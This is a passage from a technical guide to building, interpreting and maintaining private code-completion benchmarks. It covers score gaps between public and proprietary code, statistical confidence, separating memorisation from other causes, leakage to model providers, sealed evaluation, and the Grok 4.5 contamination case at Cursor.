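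A private benchmark can have stricter limits. The container doesn't need any of the project's history, and the team can disconnect it from the network instead of blocking particular sites. If the model runs on another machine, the container should be able to reach only that machine. A private answer is most likely to come from the company's own code host, code-search service or package server, which a blocklist of public addresses wouldn't cover. Build caches and editor indexes can also contain the original function, so the team should create the image from the edited code.

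The choice of tools is also a run setting. GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks through a plain terminal and 50.7% through OpenAI's Codex. A comparison between models is fair only if they all have the same tools or the team presents it as a comparison of complete products.

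## Interpreting the scores

Suppose a model scores 70 on public functions and 58 on private ones. It may have memorised some of the public answers. The private code may also use names and libraries absent from the model's training data, or the private functions may be harder to write. Any of these could produce the 12-point gap.

A company choosing a completion tool needs to know how well each model completes its code, so it can often leave the gap between public and private scores unexplained. The cause matters to a team that wants to raise the private score, because retrieval can supply unfamiliar names but does little for difficult logic. It also matters to anyone who cites the gap as evidence that memorization inflates public scores.

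### Microsoft's code and open-source code

The most thorough comparison, now old, is by Ahmed and colleagues. They tested two OpenAI models, Code-Davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 10,000 open-source and 10,000 Microsoft functions in each of two languages, C# and C++. The open-source functions came from the 10,000 most-starred projects in each language. The Microsoft functions came from the company's largest codebases, including developer tools, online services and desktop software, and the researchers excluded published files by hand. They also left out functions longer than 400 tokens.

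In one test, the model predicted a randomly chosen token from everything before it in the function. In another, it predicted a whole line. For a smaller set of 1,000 functions per group, it wrote the entire function from a description, with four randomly chosen examples in the prompt. These are the results for Code-Davinci-002:

| Measure | C#, open | C#, Microsoft | C++, open | C++, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
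| Next token correct | 71.32% | 71.59% | 71.93% | 64.42% |
| Next token correct, identifiers only | 53.65% | 53.31% | 58.99% | 46.15% |
| Next token correct, other tokens | 81.52% | 81.70% | 79.76% | 73.90% |
| Line, exact match | 24.49% | 25.07% | 33.46% | 21.63% |
| Line, edit similarity | 60.94 | 59.17 | 63.79 | 54.39 |
| Whole function, CodeBLEU | 29.88 | 23.55 | 16.90 | 13.27 |

C# token and line scores stayed about the same, while C++ scores fell sharply. Identifiers (the names of variables, functions and types) account for about 4.6 points of the 7.5-point drop in C++ token accuracy, and other tokens for about 3.8. The Microsoft sample had slightly fewer identifiers, which offset 0.9 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on C++ tokens also fell, from 62.42% to 58.38%, but its exact-match score for C++ lines hardly changed.

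The C# result is a good reason not to attribute every gap to memorisation. Popular open-source C# was just as available for training as popular C++, so if memorisation generally raised scores on public code, it should have raised the C# scores too.

Microsoft's C++ also seems to differ more from public code than its C# does. Identifiers in Microsoft's C++ split into more tokens than those in open-source C++, but there was no such difference for C#. When Ahmed and colleagues searched open and private code together for examples similar to a Microsoft function, 32.75% of the C++ results came from Microsoft's code, compared with 20.85% for C#, even though Microsoft's share of the C++ collection was much smaller.

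The experiment doesn't rule out memorisation. Code-Davinci-002 completed 33.46% of open-source C++ lines exactly, far more than in any of the other three groups. Public C++ may have been unusually repetitive, or the model may have memorised more of it. The C# scores were equal, but memorisation could still have raised the open-source score if Microsoft's code was more uniform and therefore easier to predict. The paper's abstract attributes the C++ difference to identifiers, but its discussion leaves the underlying reason open and suggests company practices, project habits or the age of the code as possible causes.

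C# scores also fell on whole functions, the task closest to what a function-level benchmark tests. When the researchers chose examples by similarity instead of at random, CodeBLEU was still lower for Microsoft's C# (24.84) than for open-source C# (30.23). But the open-source functions had about five times as many examples to draw on. When the model could use examples from both collections, its score on Microsoft's C# rose to 29.28. Its score on Microsoft's C++ reached only 15.77, compared with 23.19 for open-source C++ using open-source examples. A shortage of good examples may therefore explain much of the C# gap in that test, but not the C++ gap.

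No published study appears to have repeated this comparison with current models. The nearest follow-up, IBM's *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, has the same first author. It uses 250 public and 150 proprietary tasks in which a model must write a test that fails before a bug fix and passes after it. Developers put most of the proprietary tests in new files, compared with about 15% of the public tests, and some proprietary projects had fewer than five test files for a model to learn from. A lower score on the proprietary tasks could reflect any of these differences, or the fact that the code is private.

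Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores they measured at WeChat to a distribution shift between the company's code and public code. The large gains from retrieving WeChat's code support that explanation, but retrieval also helps on public code, so the gains can't show how much of a gap between public and private scores comes from memorization.

### SWE-Bench Pro's public and commercial tasks

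SWE-Bench Pro tests agents rather than function completion, but it offers a public–private comparison on much newer models. Deng and colleagues divided its 1,865 tasks into three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Neither tasks nor scores |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories from startups | Scores only |

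The held-out part is meant to detect overfitting. It contains the same kind of code as the public part, so a model that scored much lower on it than on the public part would probably have benefited from the published tasks. A lower score on the commercial part is harder to interpret because the code is also different.

Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones, a gap of 4.9 points. Some of that could be chance. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a limited sample, and for the gap between two success rates it is:

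SE = √( *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂* )

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of tasks. For Opus 4.1, the standard error is 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −0.5 to 10.3 points, so the true gap could be zero.

The scores often cited for GPT-5 are 23.3% and 14.9%. In the paper, both belong to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. At high effort it scored 25.9% and 15.7%. The same calculation for all the models with both scores gives:

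| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The gaps for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 are too large to be due to chance in the choice of tasks. All six gaps are in the same direction, but they aren't independent evidence because every model attempted the same tasks.

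The public scores in the table come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under these limits and 42.7% on the public leaderboard run by Scale AI, where Deng and colleagues work. Most models on that leaderboard had up to 250 turns and no cost limit. Sonnet 4's commercial score stayed at 9.1%. Subtracting that from the newer public score would be a mistake, because about 25 points of the resulting 33.6-point gap come from the change in public settings. Readers could make this mistake with the summary that Deng and colleagues wrote for a 2026 conference, which contrasts "fewer than 45%" of public problems with "fewer than 20%" of proprietary ones. Even the gaps in the table are provisional, because the paper doesn't give separate limits for the commercial runs.

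Newer models do far better on both parts. The scores below were on Deng and colleagues' leaderboards on 14 September 2026, according to a copy published by the software company Morph. All four models used the same agent software, mini-swe-agent, on both parts.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
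| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |

GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on public code but trailed it by 3.7 on commercial code. The reversal is suggestive, but each gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so Opus 4.6's lead on commercial code could be chance.

Attributing the gaps to memorisation also assumes that the tasks in both parts are equally sound. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, but its audit didn't cover the commercial ones. If a larger share of the commercial tasks are broken, every model will do worse on them, whether or not it memorised any public code.

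### How much 100 functions can show

The standard error of an average similarity score is the standard deviation of the items' scores divided by the square root of the number of items. If a model's scores on 100 functions have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible when some completions are nearly perfect and others are mostly wrong, the standard error is 25/√100, or 2.5 points. An average of 60 then has a 95% interval of about 55 to 65.

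Two models compared on the same functions need a smaller lead than this suggests, because functions that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. If *s* is the standard deviation of both models' scores and *r* is the correlation between them, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = *s*·√(2(1 − *r*)/*n*)

With a correlation of 0.7, this gives 25 × √(0.6/100), or about 1.9 points. If the team treated the scores as coming from separate sets of functions, it would get 3.5 points and miss real differences. The simplest way to account for the pairing is to subtract one model's score from the other's on each function, then take the mean and standard error of the differences.

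Smaller groups of functions need larger leads. The table uses the same assumptions throughout.

| Comparison | Functions | Standard error | Lead needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models on the whole benchmark | 100 | 1.9 | About 4 points |
| Two models on hard functions | 50 | 2.7 | About 5.5 points |
| Two models in one domain | 14 | 5.2 | About 11 points |
| One model's lead on hard functions against its lead on easy ones | 50 and 50 | 3.9 | About 8 points |

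The last row shows that we can conclude little from scores split by difficulty when there are so few functions. If model A leads model B by six points on hard functions and by one point on easy ones, the five-point difference between those leads could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that A is especially good at difficult code. Reporting results by difficulty is still useful for finding failed completions to read.

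At WeChat, using both searches raised the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 14 to 28 points, far more than these margins. The two models' scores with both searches were too close to rank them. A team should calculate its own standard deviation from the item scores.

Testing many models also inflates the top score. If 26 equally good models were tested, the highest score would beat the average by about 2.7 points through chance alone. A team can guard against this by choosing the best model on one set of functions and confirming its lead on another.

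Pass-or-fail results are less precise, because each function contributes only a yes or no. Suppose model A passes 60 functions and model B passes 52. If both models pass 46 of the same functions, then A alone passes 14 and B alone passes 6. Only those 20 functions provide evidence about which model is better. Two equally good models would split them at least this unevenly about 12% of the time, so a lead of eight functions is inconclusive.

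All these calculations assume that the items are independent. The leaderboard intervals that Deng and colleagues publish make the same assumption, but tasks from one repository tend to succeed or fail together. In SWE-Bench Pro, every model solved less than 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while some models solved more than half in others. To estimate how a model would do on new repositories, a tester should multiply the standard error by:

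√(1 + (*m* − 1)·*ρ*)

Here *m* is the average number of tasks per repository, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a repository are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). Even a *ρ* of 0.1 doubles the standard error of Opus 4.1's 4.9-point gap, from 2.8 to 5.6. Most of the increase comes from the public part, which has 731 tasks but only 11 repositories.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* draws its tasks from 140 repositories and calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole repositories. A private benchmark can do the same with services or modules. Adding more services or modules usually helps more than adding functions from those already included.

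### Separating memory from other causes

Once a gap is too large to be due to chance, the team can change one thing at a time and see whether the gap changes.

**Matched public functions.** To make the comparison fair, the team looks for a public function to match each private one, in the same language and with a similar length, age, purpose and number of outside dependencies. The quota function's match might be an open-source C++ function that reads a setting from a database and retries. Both functions should have the same kind of comment and be cut in the same way. Annotators should grade the two sets together without being told which functions are public, although in-house names will often reveal the private ones.

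Matching removes obvious differences in difficulty but not differences in familiarity. To test for the latter, the team adds the labelled context to both sets. If the score gap nearly closes, the models probably lacked information about the in-house code. If it remains, memorization could explain it, but so could harder logic or incomplete labels.

**Renamed identifiers.** Because new names can lower scores just by being less informative, the team renames the private functions in the same way to measure that cost:

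Memory effect ≈ (public score − renamed public score) − (private score − renamed private score)

Suppose renaming lowers the public score from 70 to 61 and the private score from 58 to 54. The estimate is the difference between the two drops, 9 − 4 = 5 points, which leaves 7 points of the original 12-point gap for other causes.

The estimate of the memory effect can be too low, because a model may still recognise code by its structure. It can also be too high, because public library names may be more familiar to the model than private ones, so replacing them lowers the score more even if the model has never seen the test function. Renaming only names defined within each project, and using equally natural replacements, reduces the second problem.

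The estimate is also imprecise. If the correlation between the original and renamed scores is 0.8, testing 100 public and 100 private functions gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the 5-point effect then runs from about 0.6 to 9.4. Testing 400 public functions would reduce the standard error only to about 1.8, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the private set.

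Altering the input can also challenge assumptions about which benchmarks have leaked. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré (2026) used 19 datasets to compare how eight open code models handled new input and data they had probably seen. StarCoder's sensitivity score reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems. Every model had low sensitivity scores on CVEFixes and Defects4J, two collections of real software faults that researchers often suspect have leaked. The models may have memorised less of these collections than people assumed, but the method could also have missed some memorisation.

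**Code from before and after the cutoff.** Public code written after a model's training cutoff may be easier as well as new to the model, as Cao and colleagues' 2024 experiment suggested, so comparing scores by date requires controls. Using the same repositories for both periods keeps naming and libraries fairly constant, and private functions from those periods show whether code became easier or harder. If public scores drop at the cutoff and private scores don't, memorization is a likely cause.

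This design needs plenty of recent code. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) split 1,000 data-science tasks by whether the original Stack Overflow question was posted before or after June 2024, and only 96 were newer. The average pass rate was 3.5% lower on these, but results varied by model. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. With 96 tasks, the standard error of either change is about five points, so neither is informative alone. A single cutoff date also doesn't work for all 16 models, because those released in 2026 may have been trained on the newer questions too.

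*Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) recommends cutoff splits and unseen repositories for tests in which models answer questions about a codebase. In its experiments, accuracy fell substantially when models were told to ignore their internal knowledge. Some answers repeated accepted Stack Overflow replies almost word for word, which is good evidence of memorization. The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence, because the instruction may also keep a model from using general programming knowledge that it needs.

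If private code is harder, it should lower every model's score to a similar extent. If models score higher on public code because they remember it, the gap between public and private scores should be larger for models with more exposure to that code. Odds (successes divided by failures) are a fairer way to compare these gaps than percentage points, because a weak model has few points to lose. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-4o lost 1.3 points and Opus 4.1 lost 4.9, but the odds of success fell by about 27% for both.

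Among the newer models, the odds fell by 17% for Opus 4.6, 34% for the two Muse Spark models and 47% for GPT-5.4. Greater difficulty alone doesn't easily explain such a wide range. GPT-5.4 might have memorised more public code, but it might also be weaker in the languages or kinds of work that the commercial tasks cover. Choosing the largest and smallest of four gaps after seeing the results also exaggerates the contrast.

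The team can draw firmer conclusions about models whose training data is public, because it can separate the public functions a model saw in training from those it didn't, as Riddell and colleagues did. If the model scores higher on the seen functions than on matched private ones, but not on the unseen functions, memorization is the best explanation, as long as a model trained on neither group shows no such difference. If it scores higher on both seen and unseen public functions, the private code is probably less familiar or harder.

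## Keeping the benchmark secret, current and credible

A private benchmark becomes less reliable the more a team uses it. Each run may expose the items to someone outside the team, and each round of tuning fits the team's system more closely to the same functions.

### How use wears a benchmark out

Testing a hosted model exposes the items to its provider. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) contrasts this with exams, where people remember little of the questions, whereas a provider can log the full text of every item. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that in 42% of the papers it reviewed, researchers had sent test items to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through services that didn't rule out training on them. In total, they sent about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The survey counted the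 items OpenAI could have used, which may be far more than it did use.

In function completion, the prompt doesn't contain the answer. A provider that logs the quota function's prompt gets the signature and surrounding code but not the ten lines of the body, and *Contamination Means Overestimation?* found that seeing inputs alone made no difference to large models. But if the model completes the function correctly, the log holds both the prompt and a good answer. If the team uses an outside model as a judge, the judge's prompt usually includes the reference completion. tianpan.co's *The Watermark Your Eval Set Still Needed* (2026) gives invented but plausible examples of how prompts can leak, including a hosted evaluation platform that keeps judge prompts for "service improvement" and a debug log with full requests that goes to an error tracker, which passes it on to several other companies.

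Tuning against a benchmark inflates scores even if none of its contents leak. On 100 functions, the best of 40 equally good prompt templates would appear about 3 points better than it is. The same thing happens on public leaderboards. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and published only the strongest. The competition site Kaggle limits the problem by showing entrants their scores on one set of data during the contest and ranking them at the end on another.

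### In-house models, contracts and sealed evaluation

Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, an open-source system for testing models on private benchmarks. It supports five arrangements, which differ in whom each side has to trust.

| Arrangement | Who else could copy the items | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, reached over the internet | The model's owner | The team relies on a contract |
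| Open model on the team's own machines | Nobody | The team can't test closed models |
| Trusted third party that receives both the model and the items | The third party | Both sides have to agree on one |
| Sealed hardware | Nobody, if the hardware is secure | The model's owner has to take part |
| Encrypted computation | Nobody, if the encryption holds | It is very slow |

Running open models in-house is the simplest of these and the safest for the items. A team can do all its tuning this way and save hosted models for a final comparison.

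A contract with a provider should bar retention as well as training. A provider that only promises not to train may still store the prompts, and its terms may change while it has them. Rajore and colleagues add that even a well-meaning provider can find it hard to recognise benchmark items among its users' prompts and filter them out. The team can't check whether the provider keeps its promise, so the first run with each provider gives the results least likely to be contaminated. According to Truong and colleagues, the data company Scale AI blocks models from its private SEAL leaderboards if they may already have been exposed to the prompts.

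In sealed evaluation, the model's owner and the benchmark's owner can't see each other's material. One version uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. Each owner encrypts their material, and the protected hardware decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the results. The other version, secure multi-party computation, needs no special hardware. Each owner keeps their own data, and their computers exchange random-looking messages to compute the result jointly. It requires both owners to know the model's architecture and, in the most efficient systems, to follow the procedure honestly.

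Rajore and colleagues timed these methods with Llama 2 7B on 5,153 items from LAMBADA, which asks for a missing word:

| Method | Time per item | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 25.5 GB |
| Sealed hardware | 0.0535 seconds | 25.5 GB |
| Encrypted computation | 12.3 seconds | About 199,000 GB |

Sealed hardware added about 1% to the running time. Encrypted computation took more than 200 times as long and sent about 39 gigabytes per item. Completing a function body this way would take much more time and data, because the model has to produce many tokens instead of one word.

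The larger obstacle is consent, because a company that is only a customer is unlikely to persuade a big provider to place its model in a sealed machine. The two sides also need to agree that the benchmark's owner will receive the completions. If the owner gets only a score, it can't read the failures, and reading them is much of the reason for labelling context.

Sealing prevents new leaks but doesn't reveal old ones, which a related method could help find. In *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the privacy software group OpenMined describes how it and the research group EleutherAI let outsiders query a non-public training set without seeing the data. A benchmark's owner could use such a system to search a closed model's training data for the benchmark's functions, if the developer allowed it.

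### A maintenance routine

The following routine suits a benchmark of about 100 functions:

1. **Keep an access log.** For every run, record the person, the items, the model, the account and its terms, and whether the request included the reference completions. Record where the outputs and debug logs went too.
2. **Mark the files.** *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, puts a fixed marker string in every task's settings file. Developers can use it to filter the tasks out of training data, and a model that reproduces the string has probably seen them. The marker works only where it travels with the item, so a script that sends just the code leaves it behind.
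3. **Hold back a reserve set.** Nobody tunes on it, and the team runs it only to confirm a final choice.
4. **Number every version.** *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, lists the exact commit of each benchmark it examined, because maintainers keep repairing tasks after release and the number of passing attempts depends on the version. A new version number should follow any change to the items, labels, tests, time limits or scoring.
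5. **Write the retirement rules in advance.** Retire an item if its answer has left the company, if its source code has become public, if reviewers find a fault they can't repair, or if developers have abandoned the library it uses. An item that every model completes can move to a separate set for catching regressions.
6. **Keep some items from one version to the next.** Run a few of the same models on both versions, so that the team can tell a change in the models from a change in the test.

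Deciding on retirement beforehand matters because a team that has seen the results may be tempted to drop the items its favourite model fails.

A small reserve reveals only severe overfitting. Suppose a new template gains 6 points on the 100 main functions and nothing on 30 reserve functions. With the same standard deviation and correlation as before, the standard error of the difference between those gains is about 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. It would have to be about 8 points to be convincing, or about 5.5 with 100 reserve functions. At two to four hours per function, few teams will annotate two sets of 100. An alternative that takes less annotation is to move the old reserve items into the main set at each update and replace them with new ones.

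### CursorBench and its versions

CursorBench tests coding agents rather than function completion, but it is an unusually detailed example of how a company keeps a private benchmark current. Cursor builds it from its own engineers' work. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes how a tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. Cursor then collects and cleans the pairs of requests and code.

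The requests are short and often vague. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which the median request has 390 characters but the median solution changes 181 lines. In one example, an engineer points to a retry loop and complains that it reports failure even though later attempts succeeded. The cause is a fault in a build tool, and the agent has to compare the code with production logs to find it.

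Cursor introduced the benchmark publicly in March 2026, when version 3 was current. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) recorded version 4.0 on 16 November, and 4.1 has since replaced it. Cursor publishes a list of changes with its scores:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | Editing, refactoring and bug fixing |
| 3.1 | Added codebase understanding, bug finding, planning and code review; improved the grading of some edits |
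| 3.2 | Added instruction following and advanced tool use |
| 4.0 | Added long tasks, such as investigations, managing jobs and keeping to a design |
| 4.1 | Changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time |

Scores mean little without these version numbers. Cursor's model Composer 2 scored 61.3% on version 3, and its successor, Composer 2.5, scored 27.7% on version 4.0. Without the version numbers, the newer model would look much worse.

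Even small revisions make scores hard to compare. Cursor has published results on both versions 4.0 and 4.1 for 37 combinations of model and effort level. Scores fell by 0.9 points on average, but Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort lost 4.9 points and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort gained 3.6. For these 37 settings, converting old scores by subtracting 0.9 points would typically give results that are off by about 2.3 points. Some of that error is ordinary variation between runs, which Cursor warns about. The safest course is to rerun any model that still matters.

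### How Grok 4.5 saw Cursor's code

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* said that drawing tasks from Cursor's own sessions completely avoided contamination. Later in 2026, Cursor launched Grok 4.5, trained jointly with SpaceXAI, without reporting its CursorBench score. A footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* explains that the score was left out because the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor wrote that the exact impact was unclear, and that it had removed the data for future models and was preparing a larger update to CursorBench.

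The code didn't have to become public to reach the training set, because the benchmark's owner was also helping to make the model and had contributed trillions of tokens of its data. Cursor's tasks could still have been a fair test of models from Anthropic or Google, but Grok 4.5 had an advantage that nobody could measure.

The same thing could happen to any company that gives its repositories to a model's maker, for example to get a customised model. Before sharing anything, the company should remove the test functions and their near-duplicates, as it would from its own fine-tuning data, and keep a copy of what it sends. If it later finds a mistake, it can use the copy to work out which items were exposed and score the model on the others.

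### The objection from secrecy

Private, continuously refreshed benchmarks can still be contaminated, although the description of a discussion session at the machine-learning conference ICLR says that with them "contamination becomes impossible by design". Grok 4.5 is a counterexample, and outsiders know about it only because Cursor told them. Without the tasks or the training data, they couldn't have found it themselves. They also can't check whether the tasks are fair, and OpenAI's audits found serious faults even in public benchmarks that many people had already used.

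The benchmark's owner may also have an interest in the results. The market researcher IDC (2026) notes that SpaceX now controls both Cursor and Grok, so one company ranks the models and sells some of them. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview with a Cursor engineer, calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model alongside its own.

The scores don't show whether CursorBench is rigged. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 came third on several independent benchmarks but first on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. On version 4.0, however, it ranked 73rd of 81 settings, which is evidence against rigging. Between versions 4.0 and 4.1, the eight Grok settings gained 1.3 points on average, while the other 29 lost 1.5. The longer time limit is a plausible innocent explanation, and Gemini 4 Argon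 gained about as much as Grok, but only someone who could see the changed tasks could confirm it. Epoch AI, a research group, also charts CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so its chart isn't an independent check.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) argues that a private evaluator can be biased even if it acts in good faith. Its main concern is companies such as Scale AI, which sell training data to model developers and also rank those developers' models. The same annotators may write the training answers and judge the test answers, and may therefore prefer models that write the way they do.

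To estimate the effect, the researchers used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as stand-ins for two companies' annotators. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. The two new models then answered 805 fresh questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each picked the better answer to every question. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model only 39.1% of the time. The ranking therefore depended on the judge, although neither judge had leaked a question. Language models may favour their own style more than human annotators do, so the experiment is better evidence of how the bias arises than of how large it is in real companies.

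If a company trains a model on its own code and then scores completions by their edit similarity to that code, the model benefits from having learned the house style, even if it never saw the functions in the benchmark. Advertising such a score to outsiders would be misleading. Scoring completions by running tests on them removes this advantage.

### What an owner can publish

Truong and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's owner keep the questions and answers private but publish what the test measures, how it works and the evidence that it is valid. They base this on the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose organisers guard the questions but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

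The owner of a function-completion benchmark can publish the rules for choosing and cutting functions, the annotation guide, the prompt templates and the scoring code. The owner can also publish the agreement figures and the distributions of function length, domain, difficulty and number of dependencies. None of this reveals an item, though detailed statistics for a very small domain might come close. Bansal and Maini also want evaluators to issue a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their business ties to the companies they rank.

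Publishing retired items lets readers judge the benchmark's quality, but the owner could release only the best items or substitute better ones. A cryptographic commitment prevents substitution. Before the first run, the owner combines each item with a secret random number, computes a hash of the result and publishes the hash. The hash doesn't reveal the item, and the owner can't later find a different item that produces the same hash. When an item retires, the owner publishes its text and random number so that anyone can confirm it was in the benchmark from the start. To prevent selective release, the owner should publish every retired item or let an outsider choose at random which ones to publish.

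An auditor can also inspect a random sample in confidence. If a share *g* of the items is sound, the chance that *k* random items all pass is about *g^k*. Rajore and colleagues give an example in which only 95% of a large benchmark is sound, so that 100 sampled items would all pass just 0.6% of the time. A benchmark of 100 functions would have to be shown in full to provide that many items, so a sample of 30 is more practical. If 10 of the 100 functions were faulty, the auditor would miss all of them about 2% of the time, and if five were faulty, about 16% of the time. The auditor and the people running the models should receive the same commitments, because a dishonest owner could otherwise show the auditor one benchmark and test the models on another.

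Some companies can't release even a retired function, because it shows how a product works or where it is vulnerable. Their best available substitute is to have an auditor review the benchmark under a confidentiality agreement.

### SWE-Secret and outside submissions

If outsiders can submit their own systems, the owner no longer decides which models take part or how to set them up, which answers a different part of the objection. In *SWE-bench-secret*, Kio (2024) built such a service at the University of Waterloo. The benchmark, SWE-Secret, has 457 tasks in the style of SWE-bench. Researchers submit a configuration file for their agent, and the service runs the agent in a container and returns a report and logs with the repositories' names disguised.

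SWE-Secret keeps only its choice of tasks secret. All 457 come from three popular public repositories on GitHub, so a model may well have trained on the code, the bug reports and the fixes. Kio acknowledges this and doesn't claim that researchers could never identify the repositories. SWE-Secret can keep developers from tuning an agent to its tasks, but unlike a benchmark built from unpublished company code, it can't rule out memorised answers. It also doesn't test whether a model can work with in-house libraries. The commercial part of SWE-Bench Pro comes closer to testing this.

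Kio ran two agents, both using GPT-4o, on 58 of the tasks. AutoCodeRover solved two (3.4%) and SWE-agent one (1.7%), compared with 19.0% and 18.3% on public tasks. The drop is large, but the secret tasks may have been harder. The solved tasks all dated from 2024, after the model's training data ended, whereas memorisation would produce the opposite pattern. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because the solved tasks all came from one repository, which may have had easier tasks. That repository supplied 27 of the 29 tasks from 2024 and none of the older ones.

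Running other people's agents can leak the tasks. The two agents sent their prompts to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, and an agent that can reach one outside server might be able to send the tasks to another. A company that runs other people's agents on proprietary code needs the same network limits as for its own agents. It should also check the logs for code before returning them, since disguising a repository's name doesn't hide the functions inside it.

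### A checklist for readers

These questions help a reader judge someone else's private benchmark. An owner with good answers to most of them deserves some trust, but the scores are little more than marketing claims if the owner can't answer the first three.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Who had the source code before the test? | A history of the code, and a separate answer for each model, including any the owner helped to train |
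| What does the owner sell? | A statement of its own models, its data business and its customers among the companies it ranks |
| Which version produced each score? | A version number, a list of changes and reruns of older models |
| Where did the prompts go? | Models run in-house or a contract that bars retention, and no reference completions sent to an outside judge |
| How did people choose and label the items? | Written rules, rejection counts and agreement measured before discussion |
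| Does a high score mean working code? | Test results, or evidence that similarity scores agree with them |
| How often has the owner tuned on these items? | A count of runs and a result on a reserve set |
| Is the lead larger than chance? | The number of items and a confidence interval that allows for related functions |
| Has anyone outside looked? | An audit of randomly chosen items, retired items that match earlier commitments, or a submission service |
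| Is the code like the reader's own? | The languages, domains, function lengths and share of in-house dependencies |
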